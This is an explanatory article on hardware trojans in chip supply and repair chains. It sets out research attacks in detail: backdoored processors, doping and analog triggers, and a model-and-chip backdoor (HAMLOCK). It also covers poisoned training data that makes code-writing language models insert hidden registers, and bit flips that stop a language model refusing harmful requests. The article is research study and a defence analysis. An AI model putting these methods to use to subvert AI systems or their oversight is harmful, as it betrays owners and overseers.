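# Hardware trojans and tampering through chip supply and maintenance chains

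## How chips and servers are made and serviced, and who can change them

Hardware tampering is the deliberate alteration of a chip, circuit board or finished computer by someone who designs, makes, ships or repairs it. The most studied form is the hardware trojan, a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuitry. The risk arises because the electronics industry divides its work among many companies. Many chip designers cannot afford their own factory. They license parts of the design from other firms, prepare it with other firms' software, and send the result to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to its customers' designs. Other companies package the chips, solder them to boards, and assemble and repair the servers. At each stage, someone the buyer has never met handles the product and could change it. The servers that run AI systems are made and repaired in the same way.

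A trojan usually has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once activated. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, describes a trojan in a processor's decoder, the circuit that interprets instructions. The trigger is a particular sequence of instructions, and the payload stops the processor from executing anything further. Other triggers could be a count of clock cycles, a sensor reading or a radio signal, and some trojans have no trigger and are always active. Sisejkovic and colleagues count removing circuitry as well as adding it, but only if the change is intentional, and they consider the same change a fault if it is not.

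Two broader terms are common in news reports. A backdoor is a hidden way to gain access or control, whoever put it there. A maintenance password that a manufacturer leaves in a network switch without telling buyers is a backdoor, even if the manufacturer meant no harm. A kill switch is a hidden function that disables equipment on command, such as a circuit that shuts down a solar inverter when a certain message arrives. A trojan or ordinary software can provide either one.

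### From the design to the rack

Engineers have no agreed list of the stages a chip passes through. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records Intel engineer Matthew Areno acknowledging this. Areno's white paper, *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020), uses seven stages, from concept to delivery.

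The designers of an accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in an AI server, describe its behaviour in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. They write part of the design themselves and license ready-made circuit blocks from outside vendors. Anyone at a vendor who can edit a block could hide a trojan in it, and that change would reach every chip that contains the block, across all the vendor's customers. Sisejkovic and colleagues still rate the threat as low when the customer does its design work in-house, because the person who altered the block never works on the rest of the design.

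Design software then converts the text into a network of logic gates, and places and wires the gates to produce the layout file, the drawing that the foundry works from. Some companies do this themselves, and others send the text to an external design house. The software has complete access to the design, and Areno points out that an attacker could alter the software to add a circuit that behaves properly until it receives one unusual input. Sisejkovic and colleagues name Cadence and Synopsys as the typical suppliers of layout tools, so a tampered tool could in principle reach the products of many companies. But it would have to work unattended on designs the attacker had never seen, which is much harder than editing a familiar design.

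Inserting a trojan is easier for an employee of the design house, and Sisejkovic and colleagues roughly estimate how much easier. They define the effort of inserting a targeted trojan as E = κ/τ and its potential impact as I = τ × δ. κ is the amount of reverse engineering the attacker must do, from 1 for readable design text to 5 for a finished device. τ is 2 in a place the chip's owner does not control and 1 where the owner does. δ is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design and 1 if not. A design-house employee with the readable text scores E = 1/2 and I = 2 × 2 = 4, the lowest effort and the highest impact in the study. A foundry employee who edits the layout scores E = 1.5 and I = 4, and an equipment maker's employee who swaps a good device for a bad one scores E = 2.5 and I = 2. The ranking seems sensible, but the numbers are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the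 formulas don't account for how many machines a change would reach.

At the foundry, or sometimes at a separate mask house, technicians turn the layout file into masks, the patterned plates through which light prints the circuit onto silicon. A change to a set of masks affects every chip printed with it, which could be a large share of all the copies ever sold, while a later change to particular wafers affects only the chips on those wafers. Foundry staff could add circuitry or change the electrical character of existing transistors. But the layout file shows the circuit's shapes without explaining what they do, so an employee who wants a specific effect must first work out the function of the relevant wires. An employee who skips this step could still insert, say, a gate that inverts the value on a random wire. The damage is then unpredictable, as Sisejkovic and colleagues note, and the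 trojan may never activate.

Packaging firms enclose the bare chip and connect it to its pins. They cannot redraw the circuit, but they could hide a second component or an antenna inside the package, in as many batches as they handle. According to Areno, an attacker at the stage where chips are tested and loaded with secret keys could falsify test results to hide earlier tampering, or replace good cryptographic keys with weak ones. Chips use these keys for attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. For example, an accelerator might attest that it is genuine and has loaded approved software before the operator sends it a valuable AI model. Anyone who could guess or copy the signing key could make a different chip give the same assurance.

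Board assemblers could add an implant or altered firmware to finished equipment. An implant is an extra component, such as a chip soldered onto a server board to copy the data passing along one connection. The change could affect a single board or a whole production run, and a great many people work at this stage for a current AI system. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI accelerators, reported in June 2026 that more than a million rack components for its Vera Rubin systems come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites, and that it has over 500 partners there. It is moving some of the work to the United States, where its named partners include Amkor and SPIL for packaging and testing, as well as TSMC, Foxconn and Wistron. A factory in Texas or Arizona changes which country's employees have access, a concern that also lay behind the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program, but it does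 not much reduce the number of companies involved.

### Firmware, delivery and repair

In the stages described so far, changes made later mostly affect fewer products, from every copy of a design down to one production run. Firmware is an exception. It is software that is stored in a device and runs beneath the operating system, such as the code that prepares a server's memory and disks at startup. Firmware makers can send new versions to machines already in use, so one altered update could reach every server that accepts it.

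The firmware on a server's management controller is particularly powerful. The controller is a small separate computer on the server board that lets staff control the server remotely, for example to restart it when its operating system has frozen. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication, explain that the controller works independently of the main operating system, has its own network connection, and can change startup settings and install firmware. Malicious firmware can also survive the usual remedies for an infected computer, which are reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks. The main defence is a hardware root of trust, a component that checks software before the server runs it. Guo and Tomlinson consider it effective against this kind of attack, though it comes through the same supply chain as the other components. Areno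 wrote in 2020 that much firmware ran without such a check.

During shipping, couriers, warehouse staff, customs officers and anyone who can divert a parcel have access to the finished servers. They can tamper only with the machines in that shipment, but the most extensive tests are already over. Installers then put the servers into racks, connect them and load their settings. An installer could alter any machine they can physically reach, and many more with the right password for the management network.

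Repair gets less attention than it deserves. Rekhi and colleagues include maintenance and disposal in their outline of the supply chain, but Areno's scheme ends at delivery. Sisejkovic and colleagues end with the user and say malicious changes typically do not happen there. That is a fair assumption for a telephone, but an AI data centre is different because its hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Many of those failures will require a new part and a person with permission to open the machine. Areno thinks someone with physical access could swap a simple enough component fairly quickly. A technician reaches one server per visit, whereas someone who stocks the spare-parts store or refurbishes returned boards could affect many without entering the building. Tampering with even one server can also have a wide effect, because large AI jobs run across many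 servers at once and a single failed server can halt a training run that lasts several weeks.

Each person described so far has acted alone, which is how researchers usually model the threat. Sisejkovic and colleagues suspect that cooperation is more likely in a targeted attack, and they sketch one against an aircraft. An insider at the chip company reveals what the chip is for, the design house builds in a trojan that listens for a radio signal, the packaging firm adds the antenna, and an employee of the aircraft maker fits the chip to the chosen plane. No single participant needs all the knowledge and access, but people at four organisations have to conspire, and any of them could reveal the plot.

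Buyers see little of how their chips and servers are made and serviced. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British firm Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, reports that 78% of workshop participants described their organisation's view of its AI supply chain as limited or partial. This figure is at most an indication, because the survey before the workshop had only 18 respondents and the supply chain included data and software as well as hardware.

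### Four aims of tampering

People tamper with hardware for different reasons, and proof of one kind of attack may be no evidence at all for another.

An attacker who wants to spy needs a way to get information out of the machine while it keeps working normally. Disabling the machine is simpler, because stopping one essential function is enough, but the victim will notice as soon as it happens. An attacker can also weaken security, for instance by making a chip's supposedly random numbers predictable. This does no visible harm until somebody uses the weakness to get in. Finally, an attacker can alter results, so that the machine seems to run normally but produces an output the attacker prefers.

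Altering results is probably the most demanding of these, because the attacker has to know what the numbers inside the machine mean. Making a system do something specific is much harder than making it worse at random, which can happen by accident. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed factory testing makes arithmetic errors. These errors can spoil an AI system's answers, and they give a saboteur some cover because an operator who notices a wrong answer could blame a defective chip.

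### The question about a long-running AI enforcer

One argument about advanced AI holds that a regime could entrust its founding rules and goals to an AI system, an "AI enforcer", which would uphold them for decades, perhaps long after the founders had died. Its operators could copy the software perfectly as often as they liked, but they could not keep the same chips and servers running for that long and would have to replace them, probably several times. The enforcer would therefore depend on whoever designs, makes and fits the replacements. The question is whether one or more of those people could secretly make it uphold something other than the founding rules while its overseers went on trusting it. The main concern is tampering that alters the system's results, but tampering that weakens security also matters if it lets somebody in to edit the software. Evidence that a supplier could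 eavesdrop on the enforcer or switch it off would not answer the question.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

A laboratory experiment can prove only that an attack is possible given the access and knowledge the researchers allowed themselves, which are often generous. Proof that anyone has carried out the attack has to come from a confirmed case, which shows that a particular actor used a particular method. Such a case is a poor guide to what the same actor could do by other methods.

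Finding a hidden function in a chip on sale proves that the function exists, but not that it was meant to do harm, because a test circuit that engineers forgot to switch off can look just like a deliberate backdoor. Official audits can show how often known kinds of bad parts turn up, but only within what the auditors checked. A disputed report proves very little until someone produces the altered hardware or a document that others can examine.

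Areno argues that in most cases a tester cannot try every possible input to a component. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A chip that passes testing could therefore still contain a trojan with a rare trigger, though this is not evidence that any particular chip does.

In January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed hardware trojan outside research, but they added that a company that found one might keep quiet to protect its business. The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against tampering if trojans are likely to be found and made public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each trojan in service has a 1% chance of this, independently of the others. The chance of hearing nothing is then 99% if one trojan exists, about 90% if ten exist, and about 37% if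 a hundred do. The lack of cases is therefore decent evidence against widespread tampering, provided that people are really looking, but very weak evidence against a single attack on a carefully chosen target.

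## Malicious circuits that researchers have built into chips

Most public knowledge of hardware trojans comes from researchers who built their own. Some took the role of a designer, and others that of a foundry employee who has only the finished layout. Few had an altered chip manufactured. The rest used simulation or a reprogrammable chip. These methods can show that a circuit works, but not that it would get past a manufacturer's checks.

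### The Illinois malicious processor

*Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, a 2008 paper by King, Tucek and colleagues at the University of Illinois, described a version of the open-source Leon3 processor with a hidden backdoor. Earlier researchers had designed circuits hard-wired for a single attack. For instance, a team at IBM had simulated 406 gates that made an encryption circuit leak its key and could do nothing else.

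King and colleagues thought this approach was limited. A circuit that makes a chip fail after two years is easy to design, but one that deletes a particular database is much harder, because the hardware handles only bits and has no part that corresponds to a database. They therefore added circuitry that lets attackers run software of their choice, and left the high-level part of the attack to that software.

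Their smaller design adds 959 gates. A processor normally prevents ordinary programs from touching the memory that belongs to the operating system. The added gates switch off this protection when a certain sequence of bytes passes along the processor's data bus. A program can then find the operating system's record of its privileges and give itself administrator privileges, but the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine.

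The larger design, called shadow mode, removes that drawback. It adds 1,341 gates to a processor of 1,787,958, an increase of about 0.08%, and 117 lines to a design text of roughly 11,000. The attacker first sends the target machine an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to inspect the packet before discarding it, so the contents pass through the processor. There the added circuit detects a preset sequence of bytes and loads hidden firmware from the packet into a reserved part of the cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. The firmware then monitors the program that handles logins. When someone enters the password "letmein", the firmware changes the result of the password check from wrong to right. This lets the attacker log in to any account, including the administrator's. The firmware then unloads itself.

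The attack barely slows the machine. King and colleagues ran ordinary programs while an attacker used the backdoor to log in and steal a password file, and the programs took 1.34% longer on average. The slowdown was 1.32% when the attacker stole the same file using the real administrator password. Keeping the hidden firmware active all the time slowed the machine by 13%, which an attentive operator might well notice.

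All of this ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, rather than on a custom chip. The processor ran at 40 MHz with 64 MB of memory, which was slow even for 2008, but it could run Linux. A further attack, which collected users' passwords and sent them out over the network, ran only in simulation.

The attacker must be able to edit the processor's design text, as an employee of the chip company or of a firm that licenses circuit blocks to it could. They do not have to decide in advance what the attack will be, because they can send new firmware years later, once they know what software the machine runs. This would be valuable against an AI enforcer, whose software might change many times over the decades. But someone must still get chosen data to the processor, in a network packet or on a USB drive, so a system that accepted no outside data would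 be much harder to attack this way.

### Why a rare trigger passes testing

King and colleagues expected a circuit that activates only on one specific input to pass testing almost every time. At a billion tests a second, trying every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 585 years, and random testing would take the same time on average to hit one particular 64-bit trigger.

Trying the values in order, without repeats, would halve the average. A full day of random testing would have about a 1 in 213,500 chance of activating the trojan. Testing a million chips in parallel would cut the average to about five hours, but each extra bit in the trigger doubles the time. With a 128-bit trigger, a million chips would take more than ten million billion years on average.

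A long trigger also needs little circuitry. Checking 64 bits at once takes 63 two-input AND gates, plus an inverter for each bit that has to be 0. The trigger can depend on values stored inside the chip as well as on its inputs, and King and colleagues calculate that even a modest processor, with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of cache, has at least 2^655,872 possible internal states.

Testers can do better than guessing at random by concentrating on the parts of a circuit that ordinary use rarely exercises. But factory tests are meant to find manufacturing defects, and a test that exercises every gate the designers put in may never activate a gate they don't know about. The calculation doesn't account for people reading the design, and an engineer who looked closely at those 117 extra lines might question their purpose.

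If a trigger is so rare that testers will almost never produce it by accident, it will almost never occur in service either, so the attacker needs some way to produce it deliberately.

### Automatic insertion in large designs

King and colleagues designed their circuit by hand for a small processor, but current chips can have tens or hundreds of millions of gates. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes software that adds trojans to large designs. The researchers wanted harder test cases for detection programs, because the public examples are far smaller than commercial chips.

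The software works on a netlist, the list of gates and connections that design tools produce from the text. It first looks for wires that rarely change or whose changes rarely reach an output. For this it uses SCOAP, a scoring method that engineers have used since 1980 to judge how hard a circuit is to test. Each wire n gets a score CC0(n) for the difficulty of forcing it to 0, CC1(n) for the difficulty of forcing it to 1, and CO(n) for the difficulty of observing it from outside. Popryho and colleagues combine these into a rarity score:

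R(n) = max{CC0(n), CC1(n)} + α × CO(n), with α between 0.5 and 1.

For example, each of a chip's input pins has a difficulty of 1. If eight pins feed an AND gate, forcing its output to 0 requires only one input to be 0, which scores 1 + 1 = 2. Forcing the output to 1 requires all eight inputs to be 1, which scores 8 + 1 = 9. If eight such gates, all with different pins, feed another AND gate, forcing the final wire to 1 scores 8 × 9 + 1 = 73. With random inputs, that wire would be 1 only once in 2^64 tries on average. A wire with a high score is therefore a natural place for a trigger.

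The software then chooses a trigger and a payload from a library of templates that a language model helped write. One payload adds one to an output value, and another stops a register from resetting. The software inserts the circuit, checks that the chip behaves as before while the trigger is inactive, and removes the circuit if the behavior differs. Processing the largest of seven designs, which had 1.8 million nodes and 9.7 million connections, took about 65 minutes.

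Popryho and colleagues tested the results with three leading detection programs, which use machine learning to look for suspicious patterns in the graph of gates. They had trained the programs on TrustHub, a public collection of small circuits with known trojans. HW2VEC could not process the four largest designs, and on the rarest wires it did no better than chance from the second-smallest design upwards. Netwise could process the larger designs but was less sensitive on them. NetVGE did best, with accuracy between 49% and 70%. Netwise and NetVGE flagged parts of the affected regions but could not pinpoint the trigger.

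The abstract describes this as a failure to detect the trojans, which slightly overstates how badly NetVGE did, though an accuracy of 49% would be too low for a chip company to rely on. The test was also demanding, because the programs had been trained only on much smaller circuits. The payloads were harmless stand-ins, and nobody manufactured the circuits.

The access required is similar to that of the Illinois attack, namely the ability to edit the design before it goes to the foundry, but the software reduces the amount of skilled work. It chooses a wire that is rarely active, without regard to what the wire's signal means, so it is little help to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer.

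### Trojans inside library cells

A netlist does not fully describe a chip. It lists standard cells, the ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform one logic function, but the contents of each cell come from a library that the foundry or another vendor supplies. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, hid their trojans inside these cells. An altered cell behaves normally until a chosen sequence of rare events has occurred inside it, and then gives the wrong output. The netlist does not change because it still lists the same cell.

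They tried this on four open-source designs with a 45-nanometre cell library. In a small communications circuit of 1,990 gates, altering 20 cells increased the area by 3.63% and the power consumption by 2.97%. In an encryption circuit of 160,756 gates, altering 20 cells added only 0.05% to the area and 0.04% to the power consumption. The changes would presumably be even harder to detect in a chip with millions of gates. They did not manufacture any chips, so these figures come from design software.

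Saravanan and colleagues then searched for the trojans using up to 100,000 random inputs, two methods that deliberately activate rare wires, machine-learning detectors, and a formal comparison of the altered and original netlists. None of these found the trojans, but comparing two netlists cannot reveal a difference that appears in neither, and none of the other tests examined the inside of a cell. The experiment is good evidence that the usual tools rely too much on the library being sound, but rather weak evidence that the trojans would escape a search by someone who suspected the library. Saravanan and colleagues call for checks on the cells.

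The attack also requires a lot of access. The researchers' software studies the customer's design to choose which cells to alter, and they assume the attacker has the netlist and layout as well as the library. A vendor who sold the library before the customer designed the chip would have to guess where each cell would end up. A foundry that supplied the library and later received the layout would be in a better position.

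### Language models that write tainted circuit code

Some engineers now ask language models to write hardware descriptions for them, which creates a way in for people who have never worked for a chip company. Much of the training material comes from public code repositories, and an attacker could publish poisoned examples there. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, tested three attacks of this kind on three models with about seven billion parameters each. In such attacks the poisoned examples typically make up between 1% and 5% of the training data. The model then writes normal code unless the request contains a certain phrase. One of the attacks used the meaningless string "cf", repeated three times. Another used the sentence "Make sure the code is correct", and the most subtle used the word "security" in a request for a "security Verilog module". (Verilog is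 a common hardware description language.)

When the phrase is present, the model adds two lines that create a hidden register, a small piece of storage that captures whatever enters the circuit. The circuit still passes all its functional tests. Without a defence, the attacks worked 89% of the time on average. The register only holds the data, so the attacker would need another way to extract it, such as measuring the chip's power consumption. A careful reviewer could also spot the two lines before the chip is manufactured.

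Yang, Hu and colleagues propose a defence that runs while the model writes code. A second, smaller model strips the request down to what affects the circuit's behaviour, so that "a security 8-bit synchronous counter" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter". The defence compares the code that the main model would write for each version of the request, and favours the code for the stripped version where the two differ sharply. This cut the attack's success rate to 2.16% on one set of test problems and 1.39% on another. The defence depends on the attacker hiding the phrase among words that don't affect the circuit's function, such as comments on style or quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that attackers have good reasons to do so, but concede that an attacker who knew about the defence might try something else.

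### Changing only the doping

Most of the attacks described so far reveal little about what a foundry could do alone. A foundry employee who wanted to add the Illinois circuit would have to find room for more than a thousand gates in a crowded layout and route wires to them without disturbing anything else. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues made this objection in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* in 2013, and avoided the problem by adding no gates or wires.

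Manufacturers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to give each region a positive or negative character, which lets transistors work as switches. An inverter, the simplest logic gate, has one transistor that can connect its output to the power supply, giving a 1, and another that can connect it to ground, giving a 0. Becker and colleagues showed that using the opposite dopant in part of the first transistor permanently connects the output to the supply, and that a similar swap in the second cuts the output off from ground. The gate then outputs 1 whatever its input, but its wires and the outlines of its transistors look unchanged.

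They applied this to a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator keeps two secret 128-bit values, K and c. To produce a random number r, it adds one to c and encrypts the result with K as the key:

r = AES_K(c).

AES is a standard encryption method. An outsider who knows neither K nor c has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing r. The trojan fixes all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows, so r can take only 2^n values. With n = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, and a computer making a billion guesses a second could try them all in just over four seconds.

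The change to the chip is small. With n = 32, the attacker alters four of the 32 transistors in each of 128 + 96 = 224 storage cells, or 896 transistors in all.

The generator tests itself every time the machine starts. It feeds a known sequence through its circuits and compares a 32-bit checksum of the last four outputs with a stored value. The altered circuits produce the wrong outputs, but the attacker can choose the fixed bits so that these outputs still have the right checksum. Each choice has a 1 in 2^32 chance of working, so a few billion tries in simulation should be enough. Intel had left out the usual test connections because an attacker might exploit them, which made this self-test the main check on a finished generator. The altered generator also passed a set of statistical tests from NIST, because AES output looks random even when its input hardly varies.

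Becker and colleagues also altered an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the key. No functional test could have exposed the change, because the circuit's outputs stayed correct. To recover the key, however, an attacker would have to measure the chip's power consumption.

Both results come from simulation and layout software. The researchers didn't alter an Intel product or manufacture a chip. If a foundry made such a generator, the most obvious danger for an AI enforcer would be predictable keys. Someone who could guess the key that signs its updates might be able to install a different version of the software that its servers would accept as genuine.

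### A trigger that stores charge

The doping attack is always active, but an attacker may prefer a trojan that does nothing until it is needed. Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan described the difficulty in their slides for *A2*. Hiding a trojan from tests takes extra logic, which makes it large enough that inspection and power measurements tend to catch it. Small trojans are always on, so tests tend to catch them. *A2*, published in 2016, presents a trigger that is both small and rarely active.

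*A2* describes a malicious circuit with an analog trigger, which responds to a gradually changing voltage instead of counting in 0s and 1s. A capacitor takes a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches. When the capacitor is full, the circuit forces a chosen storage cell to a chosen value. That cell could be the one that records whether the current program has administrator privileges.

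Capacitors also leak charge, so occasional switching may not activate the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each switch adds one unit of charge, 1% of the charge leaks away per clock cycle, and the trigger needs 50 units. A wire that switched once every ten cycles would keep the charge at about 10 units. If the wire switched every cycle, the charge after n cycles would be 100 × (1 − 0.99^n), which reaches 50 after 69 cycles. An attacker could therefore activate the trigger with a harmless-looking program that makes a normally quiet wire switch rapidly.

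In the 45-nanometre test design used in *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019), the analog version of A2 needs only two extra cells, a capacitor and a logic gate, which occupy 20 of the small slots into which designers place cells. A version built entirely from ordinary digital logic needs 91 cells and 1,444 slots. The attacker needs access to the finished layout and, later, the ability to run an ordinary program on the machine. *Communications of the ACM* reports that the Michigan team built the backdoor into a physical chip.

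Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, also had a chip fabricated with a trojan in it. They addressed the practical problem, raised by Becker and colleagues, of how a foundry employee could add a trojan to a layout that the customer considers finished. In related work, they inserted a trojan that leaks information through a side channel such as power consumption. They did this with an engineering change order, the routine procedure for making small, late corrections to a chip. Design software already supports such corrections, so an attacker would not have to redraw the layout by hand.

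### How the older attacks have held up

Of the older attacks, the Illinois processor is the one that a customer who can inspect the design is most likely to detect. Becker and colleagues mention two defences that followed it. One replaces with software any hardware that testing never exercised, and the other places control circuitry between untrusted blocks to make it harder for a trigger to reach its trojan. Formal verification, in which software proves that a circuit has certain properties, can also give strong guarantees. But Popryho and colleagues point out that it becomes very resource-intensive for large designs and covers only the properties that someone has specified.

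Power measurements are less helpful when a trojan is in the design text, because they usually compare a suspect chip with one known to be clean, and every copy of the chip will contain the trojan. This is a problem even when the trojan is large enough to find, as the Illinois circuit seems to be. That circuit is about one part in 1,333 of the chip, and Becker and colleagues report that power measurements can typically find trojans down to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the chip's size.

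Later work casts doubt on the claim that doping trojans are practically invisible. Trippel and colleagues describe them as hard for an attacker to control and detectable with optical microscopy, and subsequent imaging studies bear on how practical that detection is. Better microscopes do not fix the separate weakness in the self-test.

A2 has been harder to defend against. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed putting detection circuitry on the chip. Others had tried to leave the attacker no room by filling the empty slots in a layout with gates whose removal would be noticeable. Trippel and colleagues explain that this fails against A2 because layouts cannot be filled completely. Designers normally fill only 60% to 80% of a layout, since the wires need space, and even a determined effort reaches about 95%. In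 a large chip, the remaining space easily fits a trojan that needs 20 slots.

Their own defence, T-TER, instead surrounds the important wires with guard wires, because a trojan of any size has to connect to a particular wire or run right beside it. If an attacker removed a guard wire, a simple electrical test would reveal the gap. Moving the whole set of guard wires would change how signals leak between neighbouring wires, which engineers can measure. The subtlest option is to bend a guard wire out of the way, but this makes it slightly longer, which engineers can detect by sending a pulse down the wire and timing its reflections. The guard wires add about 1% in overhead, and in layout tests they blocked A2.

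That evaluation did not test T-TER on a manufactured chip, and the method requires designers to specify which wires need protection. Trippel and colleagues protected the bit that records a processor's privileges, a 128-bit encryption key, and a signal that indicates when a calculation is finished. That list is manageable, but it would probably be much longer for the arithmetic circuits of an AI accelerator, where a fault on any of a great many wires could change a result.

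*TroLLoc* (2024) combines layout hardening with logic locking, which adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (2025) aims for similar protection without the usual overhead. But defences against a foundry generally depend on the design being free of tampering when it leaves the customer. If someone had already added the Illinois circuit to the design text, T-TER would treat it as a legitimate part of the chip.

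## Experiments that changed a neural network through its hardware

The processor that King and colleagues built let an attacker log in, and A2 could give a program administrator privileges, but neither attack directly changes an AI system's answers. Other researchers have tried to change those answers by designing trojans for the chips that run neural networks or by flipping a few bits in a stored network.

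### Where hardware can change an answer

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on a number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every possible answer. An image classifier has one logit for each category, such as "cat" or "dog", and picks the category with the highest logit. A language model has one for each word or piece of a word that could come next.

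All of these numbers pass through the hardware, so an attacker could change them at several points. Changing the weights in memory affects every later calculation until someone reloads the model. An attacker could also change activations inside the chip, or change only the logits at the end. Changing a logit is the most direct way to force a particular answer, but the attacker still needs a way to trigger the change at the right time.

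Flipping one bit can change a weight greatly because of how computers store it. Many language models use 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of −0.1094, or −1.75 × 2^−4. Flipping one of the fraction bits can turn it into −1.875 × 2^−4, or about −0.117, which makes little difference. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into −1.75 × 2^12, or −7,168.

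### HAMLOCK: a backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. The paper assumes that a customer hires an outside firm to build a custom accelerator for the classifier. The customer may download a model that the attacker has already altered, or may train a clean one that the firm then alters. In both cases the attacker needs access to the model's weights and the chip's design.

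The trigger is a small patch in the image, three pixels by three in the experiments. In the simplest version, the attacker picks one neuron in the first layer, whose activation is

a = σ(w·x + b),

where x stands for the pixel values, w for the weights, b for the bias, and σ is a function that rises with its input. The attacker sets all of the neuron's weights to zero except those that read the patch. They then design the patch to suit the remaining weights, with the brightest possible pixel where a weight is positive and the darkest where it is negative. Finally, they adjust b so that w·x + b is positive for the patch and negative for ordinary images.

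As an invented example, suppose that five of the nine weights are +1 and four are −1, and that pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The patch gives w·x = 5, while a grey area with every pixel at 0.5 gives w·x = 0.5. Adding b = −4 brings the totals to 1 and −3.5, so a circuit on the chip can detect the patch by reading a single bit, the sign of the total. When the total is positive, another circuit adds a large fixed amount to the logit of the attacker's chosen category. Amgain and colleagues set this amount to 1.1 times the largest logit they had seen on a few clean images, which was enough to make the chosen category win.

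A defender might inspect the neurons in the first layer, so the researchers also made a version that uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. They tuned it with 100 sample images. The chip changes the answer only when all three neurons are above their thresholds. An ordinary image might push one of them above its threshold, but would rarely push all three at once.

With the trojan in place, the single-neuron versions misclassified every triggered image in four standard datasets, and the three-neuron version succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. Without the trojan, the altered model put at most 0.6% of triggered images in the attacker's category, so it would appear to work normally to someone who tested only the software.

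### How well HAMLOCK hides

Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two programs that scan models for backdoors, flagged none of the altered models. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes a model's answer, and there is no such pattern until the model runs on the altered chip. But both scanners also missed DFBA, a backdoor that needs no altered hardware, so the hardware attack's success in evading them is less impressive than it first appears.

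Two other programs, IBD-PSC and TED, are designed to detect individual triggered images. They detected DFBA well but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK. However, the researchers ran these tests on the model alone, which classifies triggered images correctly and so leaves little to detect. They ran two further tests, STRIP and BBCaL, on the complete system. Those also failed, but they mostly failed on DFBA too. The experiments are good evidence that checking a model separately from its chip is not enough, but much weaker evidence that a good test of the finished device would fail.

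Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either. The single-neuron versions still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked at least 89.5% of the time. The altered model already classifies triggered images correctly, so retraining on them produces no errors that would change the neurons that respond to the patch.

The added circuits are tiny because the model carries out most of the attack. They take up at most 0.10% of the area of the smallest of three accelerators and less than 0.01% of the largest. They increase power consumption by up to 3.39% on the smallest and 0.01% on the largest. These figures come from design software for a 45-nanometre process, and Amgain and colleagues do not report manufacturing a chip.

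They argue that such a small trojan would be practically impossible to detect, but they didn't test any method of detecting it in hardware. Based on the limits Becker and colleagues gave for power measurements, the three-neuron circuit might be large enough to find in the smallest accelerator, where it is about one part in 950. It probably couldn't be found in the largest, where it is about one part in 28,000.

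### The price of involving the model

An earlier trojan, which Amgain and colleagues attribute to Ye and co-workers, detects its trigger without any change to the model. Its circuit compares 72 bits from a small window of the input image with a stored pattern. This should work whatever weights the owner loads, but it requires an exact match, and a camera would rarely record the same patch identically twice. Larger triggers also require larger circuits.

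HAMLOCK avoids these problems by making the model recognise the patch, but this ties the trojan to particular weights. If the chip is built for one model, the designers know which circuit will handle which neuron. On an accelerator that runs many models, the attacker must also control the software that assigns neurons to circuits, and must prepare each new model. That would be a serious burden if the system's owners prepared the model themselves and replaced it often.

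Amgain and colleagues tested only image classifiers and exclude general-purpose GPUs, the type of chip that many AI data centres use. Swarup Bhunia, one of the team, said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that he expected the detection method to carry over to language models on custom accelerators, and described this as ongoing work. Neither his team nor the researchers who flipped bits in language models report a trojan in a manufactured chip that alters a large language model.

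### Choosing which bits to flip

Flipping bits in stored weights requires no extra circuits. The hard part is choosing a few useful bits among the billions in a model, and most bit-flip studies are mainly about that choice. Researchers flip the bits in a software copy of the model and measure the effect. This can show how fragile the model is, but not whether anyone could flip the same bits in a working machine.

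Coalson and colleagues looked for bit flips that would stop a language model from refusing harmful requests. Their program first estimates how strongly each weight affects the model's tendency to comply. It then tries flipping high exponent bits in the most influential weights, one at a time. It rejects flips that damage ordinary answers, keeps the best remaining one, and repeats the process on the changed model. It can't choose all the bits at once because two flips that help separately may not help together. Finding 25 bits in a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights took about nine days on one GPU.

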